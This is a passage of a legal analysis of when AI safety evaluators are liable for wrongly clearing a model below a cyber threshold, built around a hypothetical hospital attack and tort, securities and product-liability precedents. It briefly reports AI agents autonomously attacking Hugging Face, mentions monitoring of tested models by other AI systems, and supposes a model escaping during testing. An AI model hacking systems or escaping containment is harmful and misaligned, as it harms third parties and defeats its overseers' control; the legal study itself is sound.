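An investor who never read the finding might argue that it raised the share price he paid. US courts accept a version of this argument in federal securities fraud cases, but the California Supreme Court refused in *Mirkin v. Wasserman* (1993) to let it replace actual reliance in state claims for fraud and negligent misrepresentation.

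Reliance must also be justifiable given what the claimant knew. The evaluator has a good defence if the bank bought access to a later version than the report covers, or if the bank quotes the words "below the threshold" and ignores the next sentence, which gives a confidence interval that extends above the threshold.

English courts also consider whether the claimant could easily have checked the statement. In *Steel v NRAM* (2018), a borrower's solicitor carelessly told a lender that the borrower was repaying its whole loan, and the lender gave up its security. The UK Supreme Court rejected the lender's claim because the lender's own file would have shown the mistake. The bank in the hospital case has no such file and could hardly discover by itself that the evaluator had tried each task only once.

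A careless claimant may still recover part of its loss. If a jury found an insurer 25% responsible for its own loss because it ignored warnings from its engineers, the insurer's $10 million claim would normally fall to $7.5 million.

### The securities-law route for investors

US securities law gives some investors a claim that does not depend on section 552. A company that offers shares to the public must file a registration statement. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, an expert who consents to being named as having prepared or certified part of that statement can be liable to buyers of the shares if that part was materially false. The buyers generally do not have to prove reliance or negligence. The expert avoids liability by proving that it investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe that its part was true.

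The investor in the hospital case cannot use section 11, because he read the summary on a website. He could have used it if the developer had included the clearance in its registration statement with the evaluator's consent and he had bought shares in that offering. An evaluator can avoid this liability by refusing consent, as credit rating agencies have done. Without section 11, an investor would usually need to prove fraud, or something close to it, under the general antifraud rule.

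### When the developer hid information

If a developer hides a failed internal test, an evaluator that did competent work is not negligent for missing it. But the evaluator cannot accept everything it receives, particularly after a warning sign. In *Ultramares*, a Stern employee added $706,843 of fictitious sales to the ledger by hand. Touche said it had sampled about 200 invoices but did not claim that these included any of the 17 behind the new entry. The New York Court of Appeals considered sampling insufficient for an item that so obviously needed checking. Similarly, if a model scores far below results the developer has already published, the evaluator should ask why before reporting a clearance.

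A developer's deception does not excuse a careless evaluator from liability to a reader to whom it owed a duty, but it may reduce what the evaluator pays. Suppose a jury holds the developer 80% responsible for an insurer's $10 million loss and the evaluator 20%. In states that make each defendant pay only its own share, the evaluator owes $2 million. Under joint liability, the insurer can collect the full $10 million from the evaluator, which must then try to recover $8 million from the developer and is likely to recover little if the developer is bankrupt.

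German courts have also allowed such a claim. In a 1994 case before the Federal Court of Justice, the seller's side had kept a property valuer from properly inspecting a house's attic, where the roof timbers were rotten. The valuer reported that the house needed no significant repairs. The court held that the valuer's contract with the seller also protected the buyer, and that the seller's deception did not defeat the buyer's claim.

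The developer's own claim is much weaker. The developer, or a bankruptcy trustee raising money for its creditors, might sue the evaluator for failing to discover what the developer's managers had hidden. US courts can reject such claims under the doctrine of *in pari delicto*, which bars a wrongdoer from recovering for a wrong in which it took part. In *Kirschner v. KPMG* (2010), New York's highest court applied the doctrine to a trustee for creditors of Refco, a broker whose executives had hidden its losses. The court treated the executives' fraud as the company's own unless they had totally abandoned the company's interests. But in *NCP Litigation Trust v. KPMG* (2006), New Jersey's highest court let a trust sue an allegedly negligent auditor on behalf of innocent shareholders.

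In the English case *Stone & Rolls v Moore Stephens* (2009), a company whose controlling owner had used it for fraud could not sue its auditors for failing to notice. The UK Supreme Court has since narrowed that decision and now weighs the purpose of the rule that the claimant broke, other public policies and whether refusing the claim would be proportionate. A developer whose chief executive ordered staff to hide a test would probably still lose a claim against its evaluator. That is less certain if one engineer hid the test from both the evaluator and the company's management, because the developer could argue that it was deceived too.

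## Claims for injury and damage caused by a model the evaluator cleared

The patients in the hospital case never saw the evaluator's report. That would defeat a claim for purely financial loss, but not necessarily one for physical injury, because courts find a duty of care more readily when somebody is hurt. Courts worry less about unlimited liability for injuries than for financial losses, and a patient, unlike a bank, cannot bargain for a warranty beforehand.

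Proposals for AI liability also start by distinguishing physical injury from economic and emotional injury. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that negligence should be the main basis for claims against developers. He treats tort law chiefly as a way to govern serious risks of physical injury, but proposes that courts extend negligence to economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much like a human wrongdoer.

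### Section 324A

In the US, the patients would rely on section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. It applies to someone who undertakes a service for another and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect third parties or their property. If that person does the work carelessly, a third party can sue for the resulting physical harm on any one of three grounds.

| Ground | The patients' argument | The evaluator's answer |
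|---|---|---|
| The carelessness increased the risk | Without the clearance, the developer would have added safeguards | The capability was in the model before the test |
| The defendant took over its client's duty to the third party | The developer left cyber testing to the evaluator | The developer also ran its own tests, or owed the patients no duty |
| The client or the third party relied on the work | The developer released the model because of the clearance | The developer would have released it anyway |

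The evaluator has a fairly strong defense to the claim that it increased the risk. Many courts ask whether the defendant left the victim worse off than if it had done nothing, and failing to find an existing danger does not meet that test. The patients would need evidence that the developer would have held the model back if it had received no report.

Courts disagree about whether a defendant takes over a duty only when it replaces its client's efforts entirely or also when it does part of the work. Developers' own staff usually test for the same capabilities, so an evaluator can often argue that it merely supplemented their work.

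Reliance is the ground for liability under section 324A that best fits a threshold evaluation, because the developer's reliance is enough even if the patients have never heard of the evaluator. The Supreme Court of Georgia adopted section 324A in *Huggins v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Company* (1980), a claim against an insurer, after Georgia decisions had conflicted over whether an employer's reliance was enough.

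The rule, as worded in *Roe v Kansas Dept Of SRS*, covers services rendered "gratuitously or for consideration", so refusing fees would not exempt METR. But another ruling published by the Kansas Judicial Branch requires evidence that the defendant assumed an obligation or intended its services to benefit someone else. An evaluator that tests a public model uninvited will often fall outside the rule because it provides no service to the developer.

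California's version has five elements, which Advocate Magazine's *Absent a special relationship between plaintiff and defendant* takes from *Artiglio v. Corning Inc.* (1998). In that case, women with silicone breast implants sued Dow Chemical, which had researched the toxicity of silicones for Dow Corning, the implants' manufacturer. The California Supreme Court ruled for Dow Chemical because the company's general research was too remote from the safety of the implants. A test against a named cyber threshold is much closer to the eventual harm, because the threshold exists to prevent attacks. Still, there is little law on hired safety experts. When the California Court of Appeal considered whether a safety consultant owed a duty to its client's workers, it noted that the state supreme court had never applied the five elements to such a consultant.

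### Testers, endorsers and referees

US courts have allowed injured people to sue organisations that approved a product without making or selling it. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a woman slipped on a vinyl floor in new shoes she had bought because of *Good Housekeeping*'s seal of approval. A California appeal court let her sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation, but not for breach of warranty or strict liability. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corp.* (1967), a federal court in Delaware let a claim proceed against Underwriters' Laboratories, which had approved the design of an extinguisher that exploded and injured a user.

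The patients could not use *Hanberry* because they did not rely on any seal. *Hempstead* helps them more because it rests on section 324A, under which the manufacturer's reliance can be enough.

*Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997) may help people injured by a cleared model sue the evaluator. Several California school districts had recommended a former employee without mentioning complaints of sexual misconduct against him. Another district hired him, and a 13-year-old student alleged that he assaulted her. The California Supreme Court held that she could sue the districts that wrote the references, even though she had never read them, because the new employer had relied on them. The court limited this duty to misleading statements that create a substantial and foreseeable risk of physical injury. A threshold clearance is similar to a reference because it is given to someone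 who will decide whether to expose other people to a risk. The analogy is weaker if the evaluator was merely careless, since the districts allegedly knew of the complaints.

Courts have been less willing to impose duties on publishers. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's contents. An evaluator could cite this case if it published general research, but the case is a poor comparison for an evaluator that ran the tests itself, because the publisher neither wrote nor tested anything.

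### Ships, aircraft and wells in English law

In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock* (1995), a ship carrying metal developed cracks at sea. A surveyor for a classification society, which inspects and rates ships, first called for permanent repairs but then let the ship sail after temporary ones. It sank a week later. The cargo owners lost about $6 million and recovered only $500,000 from the shipowner, so they sued the society for the rest. The House of Lords held that the society owed them no duty of care, even though the loss was physical. International rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, who normally insure their goods. A duty would have disturbed that division and added another layer of insurance.

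Three years later, the Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in a case about an aircraft. In *Perrett v. Collins and Others* (Lloyd's Law Reports, 1998), an inspector had approved a kit aircraft and an association had certified it fit to fly. The aircraft, whose propeller did not match its gearbox, crashed and injured a passenger. The court held that both the inspector and the association owed the passenger a duty of care. Lord Justice Hobhouse considered *Marc Rich* irrelevant to personal injury claims that fit established principles.

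The passenger had suffered bodily injury and, unlike the cargo owners, had no commercial rules to rely on. The aircraft also could not lawfully fly without a certificate, so the inspector had control over whether anyone boarded it. In *Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council* (2006), by contrast, British geologists had surveyed well water in Bangladesh without testing for arsenic, and a man who drank contaminated water sued. The House of Lords rejected his claim because the geologists neither controlled the water supply nor were responsible for making it safe.

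An evaluator resembles the aircraft inspector if the developer needs its certificate before release, but is closer to the geologists if the developer treats its report as one piece of evidence among many.

### The PIP breast implants

The closest precedent for the hospital case is the litigation over implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company. EU law required a notified body to assess the implants, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification firm, to do it. According to a criminal investigation, PIP used unapproved silicone gel from October 2002. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen explain in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that the gel was a cheap industrial type, and that PIP kept the purchases out of its records and falsified invoices for medical gel. French inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010. PIP entered liquidation two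 weeks later, so many women looked for another defendant.

TÜV's job was to assess PIP's quality system and the implants' design file. It approved the system in 1997, renewed that approval three times, and certified the design in 2004 and 2009. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited PIP eight times and announced every visit in advance. The German courts found that it never examined PIP's business records or ordered a check of the implants.

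Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed, claimed €40,000 from TÜV. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had checked delivery notes and invoices. The trial court found that she had not proved any harm or that her own implants contained industrial gel. The appeal court held that TÜV was certifying products for market access rather than protecting patients, and that extending its contract to protect third parties would make its liability unlimited.

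Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, what the medical devices directive required. In *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the EU court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all necessary steps. The court also held that notified bodies act to protect patients. However, the directive did not give patients a right to damages, so whether they could sue depended on national law.

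In June 2017 the German court rejected Schmitt's claim because nobody had established any warning sign that TÜV should have acted on. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same court accepted that a notified body can be liable to patients if it breaks the rules on certification. It sent that case back to a lower court to decide whether TÜV had broken those rules.

The French cases took longer. According to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021), a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, along with a company in the same group that had carried out checks at the factory. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment in 2015, and in 2018 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned the reversal. In February 2021, in a separate action, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to hold TÜV liable. The Paris court also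 held TÜV liable in May. TÜV's lawyer told Le Quotidien du Médecin, a medical newspaper, that the Paris court had rejected a large part of the claims, and that an appeal court in Versailles had reached the opposite conclusion on liability that January.

The Cour de cassation confirmed TÜV's liability in May 2023 because of a mismatch between PIP's gel purchases and its implant production (*Pourvoi n° 21-14.843*, 2023). PIP bought no approved gel in 2004, yet made about 20,000 implants that year. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department, and some told investigators that raw material supplies were among the first things an audit covered. TÜV objected that spotting the shortage would have required a complicated comparison of orders, stocks and output, which it had no reason to make. The court considered the mismatch an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit.

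In a parallel judgment, *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the Cour de cassation criticised auditors who had played down the departures they found from PIP's approved system, recommended keeping the certification and grown increasingly close to the company. It allowed claims from people outside the EU because people there also trust the European safety mark. It also accepted compensation for women's anxiety about their implants.

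However, the court overturned parts of both appeal judgments because their dates were inconsistent. The Aix judges had blamed TÜV for certification from April 2001, before the fraud began, although they thought an audit in November 2004 should have exposed it. The Paris judges had made TÜV responsible only from September 2006, although the purchasing records were already suspicious in 2004.

In the latest reported outcome, on 29 January 2026, the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay 371 women, most of them British, between €6,000 and €47,000 each, according to the news agency EFE. Earlier orders had covered only advance payments. The total is therefore between about €2.2 million and €17.4 million, and the women's lawyer expects more decisions over the next two years. In 2018 he estimated the potential bill at €6 billion, assuming €15,000 for each of 400,000 women, according to Le Quotidien du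 Médecin. Claims for physical injury can evidently also become very large when a product is sold worldwide.

### The scope of the task

The French and German courts disagreed less about the law than their results suggest. Both accept that a notified body can be liable to patients and that it must investigate warning signs. In Schmitt's case, the German court had no finding that such a sign existed, whereas the French courts had evidence that auditors had looked at purchasing records containing one.

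An evaluator can therefore limit its task, but it cannot ignore what it sees while doing that task. Suppose a developer hires an evaluator only to review the results of 40 cyber tasks, and the developer's logs show that staff ran 60. The 20 missing results are comparable to PIP's missing gel. The evaluator did not promise to audit the developer's honesty, but it should ask for those results before it clears the model.

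Greater access to a developer's systems increases an evaluator's risk of liability for missing warning signs. METR's team at Anthropic can use many internal systems, so a claimant could argue that the team had access to far more warning signs than an evaluator that received only a finished model. The team's contract should state which records it has agreed to examine, since no court could expect six people to read everything they can open. The criticism of TÜV's closeness to PIP is also relevant to evaluators who share an office with the developer's staff.

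The published wording should also match the scope of the evaluator's task. If an evaluator tested only network intrusion but wrote that "the model is safe to release", a court could conclude that it had taken responsibility for dangers it never examined.

### The hospital patients' claim

The patients can credibly argue that the evaluator owed them a duty. The developer paid for a test against a threshold meant to prevent cyberattacks, then released the model without extra safeguards because the evaluator had cleared it. That satisfies the reliance ground in section 324A if the developer's records confirm that it relied on the clearance. Courts seldom require people to protect strangers from criminals, but they are more willing to do so when preventing crime is the purpose of the service. The patients must still prove that the evaluator was careless and that a better test would have prevented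 the attack.

The hospital could sue under section 324A for damaged equipment, but its claim for corrupted records depends on whether the court counts them as property. Businesses that lost only trade cannot sue under the section. In England, the hospital would also have to overcome *Marc Rich*, although no contract or conventions like those that governed the ship's cargo applied to it.

French law may favour all of these claimants, because a person harmed by a breach of contract can rely on that breach in a tort claim even if they were not a party to the contract. But in 2024 the Cour de cassation let defendants apply the contract's liability limits to such claims. In Germany, the patients could not rely on the medical device rules and would have to persuade a court that the civil code's general protection of life and health imposes a similar duty on AI evaluators.

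### Finding a danger under a duty of secrecy

An evaluator may instead find a dangerous capability and report it to the developer, which releases the model anyway and forbids the evaluator from publishing the finding. Neither US nor English law imposes a general duty to warn strangers about a danger that someone else created.

The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect an intended victim, despite their duty of confidentiality. But in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), it refused to require a warning to the public about a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child. An evaluator that discovers a model's general ability to attack networks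 cannot identify the eventual victim, so its position is closer to *Thompson*.

A Pennsylvania case more closely resembles AI evaluation. According to Midpage's summary of *Reeser v. NGK North American, Inc*, an engineering firm tested a beryllium plant in 1971 and 1982 and found emissions above federal limits. It told the plant's owners but not the government or the neighbours. A resident who blamed the emissions for her lung disease sued the firm under section 324A, and the trial court ruled for the firm before trial. An evaluator would likewise argue that it was hired to inform its client.

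An evaluator is less likely to be held liable for saying nothing than for making a misleading statement. In *Randi W.*, the California court distinguished between saying nothing about an employee and giving a reference that leaves out the danger. If the developer advertises that the evaluator "completed a full cyber assessment" and the evaluator lets its name be used, injured people could argue that the evaluator helped create a false impression. The evaluator's contractual right to withhold its name should therefore include the right to withdraw it later. If the evaluator finds that a clearance it published was wrong, it should publish a correction, because other people may still be relying on the clearance.

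Evaluators may be free to warn even when they have no duty to. In the English case *W v Egdell* (1990), a psychiatrist engaged by the lawyers of a patient in a secure hospital examined the patient, found him dangerous and sent the report to the hospital without permission. The Court of Appeal held that the public interest justified the disclosure. But relying on that justification after breaching a contract is risky, and a clause that permits disclosures required by law does not help if no law requires the disclosure. California's SB 53 protects some AI developers' employees who report catastrophic risks, but it may not cover an outside evaluator's staff.

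Ramakrishnan adds that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. It also gives them a reason to insist on secrecy. EU medical device law addressed this problem by requiring a notified body to inform the authorities when it suspended or withdrew a certificate. AI evaluators could negotiate a similar right to report serious findings to a named government body. This would warn someone able to act without publishing instructions for attackers.

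### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products without proof of negligence, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. If the developer released its model in the EU after that date, the patients could sue the developer under the directive, but they would still have to prove a defect, damage and causation.

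The directive does not make an evaluator liable if it only tests and reports. The businesses it does make liable include manufacturers, component makers, importers and, in some circumstances, distributors. An evaluator's report is information about a product, not a product itself. But an evaluator could become a component maker if it also supplied software that the developer built into the model's safeguards, such as a filter for requests to write malware. This is a good reason to keep testing separate from selling safety tools.

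The new directive leaves negligence claims available, as its predecessor did. In the *Schmitt* judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union noted that the old rules did not exclude claims on other grounds, such as fault. Under the new directive, a developer cannot reduce what it owes the patients by blaming someone else's act or omission. The developer can still ask a national court to make the evaluator reimburse part of the compensation, so even an evaluator outside the directive could pay part of what the developer owes under it.

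## Proving that the evaluator's mistake caused the harm

Patients who show that the evaluator owed them a duty and tested carelessly still have to prove that careful testing would have prevented their injuries. Courts usually begin with the "but-for" test, under which they consider whether the injury would have happened even without the carelessness. In the hospital case, the answer depends on the series of events that would have followed careful testing.

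| What would have happened after a careful test | Invented probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| The test finds the capability | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| The developer adds safeguards or holds the model back | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Those measures stop this attacker | 0.7 | 0.39 |
| The attacker cannot get equal help elsewhere | 0.8 | 0.31 |

The probabilities are invented, and each is conditional on the steps in the rows above it having happened. Every step is likely, but the product is about 0.31, well below the civil standard that causation be more likely than not. If the four steps were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 0.84 for the product to reach one half.

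Courts rarely multiply probabilities like this. A jury that discussed the steps one at a time might find each likely and decide for the patients, so the evaluator's lawyers would want the judge to ask the jury a single question about the whole sequence. The patients' lawyers would reply that the steps are connected, because a capability obvious enough for any careful tester to find would also alarm the developer more. If that raised the first two figures to 0.95 each, the product would be just over one half.

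### Whether a careful test would have found the capability

If the developer kept the model, an expert can run the test again, which claimants in medical cases can rarely do. To be fair to the evaluator, the expert has to use only what was available at the time of the original test. An expert who uses prompts from the criminal's chat logs, or a technique published after the evaluator cleared the model, proves only that the capability existed, not that a competent test would have found it.

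Suppose the model completes a certain intrusion in 5% of attempts, and that the attempts are independent. Making 32 attempts instead of one raises the chance of revealing the capability from 5% to 81% (1 − 0.95³²). If the model succeeds in only 1% of attempts, 32 attempts have a 28% chance of revealing it. An evaluator that made one attempt when reasonable care required 32 was negligent in both cases, but at the 1% rate its negligence probably made no difference.

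### Whether the developer would have acted

A developer can still release a model that has crossed a threshold, so the patients need evidence of what this developer would have done, such as internal messages or its response to earlier warnings. OpenAI, for example, paused the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over security concerns, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. A similar decision by the developer in the hospital case would help the patients.

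A written commitment would help too, but developers can change their commitments. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Someone suing over the evaluation of an Anthropic model could have relied on the earlier pledge, but would now also have to address whether Anthropic had such a lead at the time. The change matters less if suitable safeguards were ready, because the claimant then has to show only that Anthropic would have used them.

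Evidence against the developer can help the evaluator. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. If the patients in the hospital case proved the same about the developer, the evaluator would argue that the developer would have ignored its warning too.

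A law requiring developers to act when a model crosses a threshold would remove much of this uncertainty. In the week of California's suit, a panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended mandatory independent testing. CalMatters reports that the panel also wants state officials to have the power to shut down a dangerous system if its developer refuses to contain it.

The developer may also have had a clearance from a second, independent evaluator. The first evaluator can then argue that the developer would have relied on that clearance and released the model anyway. But a careful test by the first evaluator would have left the developer with two conflicting reports, and a cautious developer would have investigated. If the second clearance lowers the chance that the developer would have acted from 0.7 to 0.5, the overall probability that the first evaluator's mistake caused the harm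 falls from 0.31 to 0.22.

If both evaluators were careless, each could blame the other's report, and a strict but-for test might excuse them both. Courts have long avoided that result in fire cases. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a railway could be liable for a fire that merged with another, even if the other fire would have destroyed the property by itself. The analogy to evaluators works only if either clearance alone would have been enough for release.

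### Whether safeguards would have stopped this attacker

Claims about missing security often fail because the plaintiff can't prove that the lack of security caused the harm. In *Saelzer v. Advanced Group 400* (2001), several men assaulted a delivery worker at a California apartment complex. Her expert said that more guards and working gates would have prevented the attack. The California Supreme Court ruled against her because nobody had identified the attackers, who might have been tenants entitled to use the gate.

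The hospital patients may have better evidence. If the criminal used the model through the developer's own service, the logs may show every request, and an expert can send the same requests to a version with the safeguards added to see whether it refuses. This test would not show how the criminal would have responded to a refusal. A skilled criminal might have rephrased the request or broken the task into harmless-looking parts. If the developer let users download the model, there may be no logs, and the criminal could have removed the safeguards.

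The evaluator would also question how good the safeguards were likely to be. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, METR has told Congress that many frontier developers mainly use other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or prompts to restrain them. That testimony concerned models under test, so it is only indirect evidence about filters that block a criminal's requests to a released model.

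### Whether the attacker could have used another model

The evaluator would look for another model that could have done the same work on the day of the attack. A similar benchmark score would not be enough if the other model would have refused the requests or if the criminal had no access to it. Logs showing that the criminal tried two other models first and failed would be strong evidence for the patients.

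A delay in the attack would have helped patients more than the hospital. If the criminal would have needed another month to find a substitute, the hospital would still have been attacked and would have lost nearly as much. But most of the patients injured on the actual date would have gone home by then, and they can argue that the delay alone would have prevented their injuries. For such a patient, the chance in the last row of the table might be 0.95 rather than 0.8, which raises the product to 0.37.

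### When a crime breaks the chain

Even if a careful test would have prevented the attack, a court must still decide whether the evaluator is legally responsible for what a criminal did. US lawyers call this proximate or legal cause. A deliberate crime often relieves an earlier careless party of liability, but not if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless.

New York's highest court applied that exception in *Kush v. City of Buffalo* (1983). Two teenagers working at a school stole chemicals from an unsecured storeroom and left them outside, where an eight-year-old found them and suffered burns. The court held that the theft did not excuse the school authorities, because they had a duty to secure the chemicals against that kind of act. English law is similar. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a client's house unlocked while he went to buy wallpaper, and had to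 pay for the jewellery that a thief took.

By contrast, in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued manufacturers of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that the bombers had turned into an explosive. The Tenth Circuit rejected their claims and treated the bombing as the legal cause of the injuries.

A cyber evaluator is in a similar position to the school authorities in *Kush*. The developer sets a cyber threshold because criminals may use the model to attack networks, so the evaluator cannot claim that such an attack was unforeseeable. The exception would not help the patients if the evaluator had tested only the model's knowledge of biology.

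The developer's conduct could break the chain of causation more easily than the criminal's. If the developer's own staff had found the capability and management released the model anyway, management already knew of the danger that the evaluator missed. That evidence would also undermine a claim under section 324A that the developer relied on the evaluator.

### Harm outside the purpose of the test

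English courts separately ask whether the loss falls within the scope of the defendant's duty. Lord Hoffmann's example in the *SAAMCO* case (1996) is a doctor who carelessly tells a mountaineer that his knee is sound. The mountaineer goes on a climb he would have skipped if he had known the truth, and an avalanche injures him. The doctor is not liable, because the injury has nothing to do with the knee.

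The UK Supreme Court refined this approach in *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* (2021). The society had bought interest-rate swaps to protect itself against changes in the cost of funding its mortgages. Its auditor, Grant Thornton, wrongly advised that hedge accounting would keep swings in the swaps' value from distorting its accounts. When the error came to light, the society no longer had enough regulatory capital and closed the swaps at a cost of more than £32 million. The court held that the loss fell within the auditor's duty, because the purpose of the advice was to help the society judge whether it had enough capital to hold the swaps safely. The damages were still reduced by 50% for the society's own carelessness.

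On the same day, in *Meadows v Khan*, the court decided a claim against a doctor who had failed to discover that a woman carried the gene for haemophilia. Her son was born with haemophilia and also had autism, which was unrelated. She would have ended the pregnancy if she had known about the haemophilia. The court awarded her £1.4 million for the costs of the haemophilia, but not the £9 million she claimed for both conditions, because she had consulted the doctor only about haemophilia.

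A useful but inconclusive test is whether the same loss would have happened if the advice had been correct. Suppose the evaluator cleared the model on network intrusion, and the criminal used it only to write an email that tricked a nurse into giving up her password. The email would have worked even if the model had been as weak at intrusion as the report stated, so the injuries probably fall outside the evaluator's duty. The injuries fall within that duty if the criminal used the intrusion capability that the evaluator missed.

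### Compensation for a lost chance

Under the ordinary rule, patients recover their full loss if there is a 51% chance that the evaluator's mistake caused it, but nothing if the chance is 31%. Some courts instead compensate claimants for losing the chance of a better outcome. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a Massachusetts doctor failed to detect stomach cancer in a patient who then had a 37.5% chance of survival. The patient's estate recovered 37.5% of the $875,000 loss from his death, or about $328,000. By the same reasoning, the hospital patients' $50 million claim would be worth about $16 million.

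There is a good argument for extending the lost-chance rule to evaluators. If an injury followed each of 100 careless clearances, and each clearance had a 31% chance of having caused it, the evaluators would have caused about 31 of the injuries but, without the rule, would pay for none. However, the Massachusetts court limited its decision to medical malpractice, partly because medicine has reliable survival statistics. Nobody has comparable figures for how often developers act on a warning or how often criminals find another model. California's Court of Appeal rejected the lost-chance approach even for medical claims in *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991).

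The House of Lords also refused such a claim in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), where a doctor's mistake had reduced a cancer patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. English courts are more willing to compensate a lost chance when the loss is financial. In *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), a company whose solicitors had advised it carelessly had to prove that it would have sought better terms from a seller, but had to show only a substantial chance that the seller would have agreed. Under this rule, the insurer with the $10 million loss could recover about $4 million if it proved that it would have demanded extra safeguards, and that there was a 40% chance that the developer would have agreed and thereby prevented the attack. French courts accept claims for a lost chance more widely, including for personal injury.

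### Shifting the burden of proof

Carelessness sometimes removes the evidence needed to prove that it caused harm. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard and lacked the sign California law required for pools without one. Nobody saw what happened, and a lifeguard would have been a witness, so the California Supreme Court required the motel to prove that its breach had not caused the deaths. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2017 for pool supervisors who grossly neglect their duty to watch swimmers.

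The same argument can be made against an evaluator that skipped a test or kept no transcripts. English courts can respond less drastically by interpreting the surviving evidence in the claimant's favour. The Court of Appeal did this in *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), where a seaman claimed for hearing loss against a shipping company that should have measured the noise on its vessels but had not.

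But an inadequate test deprives the court only of what a proper test would have found. It doesn't affect evidence about the developer's plans, the strength of its safeguards or the criminal's alternatives. If a court treated the first step in the table as certain, it would still be left with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.39. The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets courts presume causation in some technically complex cases, but the patients could use that presumption only against the developer.

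### Dividing the damages

If the patients prove causation, a US jury usually assigns each responsible party a percentage of the fault. States disagree about whether a criminal should receive a share. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a California jury assigned 75% to a man who shot a customer outside a bar, 20% to the bar and 5% to the customer. Tennessee's Supreme Court refused to allow such a comparison in *Turner v. Jordan* (1997), where a psychiatric patient had attacked a nurse. It reasoned that an attack should not reduce what a party owes for carelessly failing to prevent it.

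A jury can assign more fault to a negligent party than to the criminal. After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, a New York jury assigned 68% of the fault to the Port Authority, which owned the complex and had received warnings about its garage, and 32% to the bombers. New York's highest court later reversed the liability finding because the Port Authority had governmental immunity.

Suppose the jury in the hospital case assigns 50% of the fault to the criminal, 35% to the developer and 15% to the evaluator. Of the $50 million in damages, $30 million is for medical costs and lost earnings and $20 million is for pain and suffering. Neither the criminal nor the developer can pay.

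| Rule | What the evaluator owes the patients |
|---|---|
| Each party pays only its own share | $7.5 million |
| The same, but the jury may not assign a share to the criminal | $15 million |
| California's rule | $33 million |
| Each party is liable for the whole amount | $50 million |

In California, each defendant is liable for all of the economic loss but only its own share of the pain and suffering. Although the jury found the evaluator only 15% at fault, the evaluator is liable for $30 million in economic loss and $3 million for pain and suffering, which is more than its $20 million in assets. When several wrongdoers cause the same damage, English law generally makes each of them liable to the claimant for all of it.

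### What California's AB 316 forbids

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, limits a defendant's ability to blame the model itself. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system alleged to have caused harm may not argue that the system caused it autonomously. The defendant may still present any other affirmative defense, including evidence on causation or foreseeability, and evidence that other people or entities were at fault.

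The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reports no known case in which a defendant won with the argument the bill forbids, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It cites Air Canada, which told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed. Two business groups feared that the bill would also bar evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The final text expressly allows evidence on all three, after amendments that the California Legislature's *AB 316* describes as clarifying the bill's effect on defenses and evidence.

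AB 316 does not mention evaluators. The committee discussed developers and deployers, and a legal analysis on Mondaq adds companies that customise a model or build it into a product. Read literally, though, the statute covers evaluators, because they use a model when they test it and modify it when they retrain it to remove its refusals. An evaluator could argue that the legislature meant only the use that led to the harm, but the text does not state that limit.

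The question hardly matters in the hospital case, because a human criminal directed the attack. The evaluator would argue that the developer would have released the model anyway or that the criminal had alternatives, and AB 316 allows both arguments. The question matters more if a model escapes during the evaluator's own test and damages another company's network. In that case, the evaluator is clearly a user and could not defend itself by saying that the model acted on its own. It could still try to show that the developer had misdescribed the model, or that another firm had left a security flaw in the test environment.

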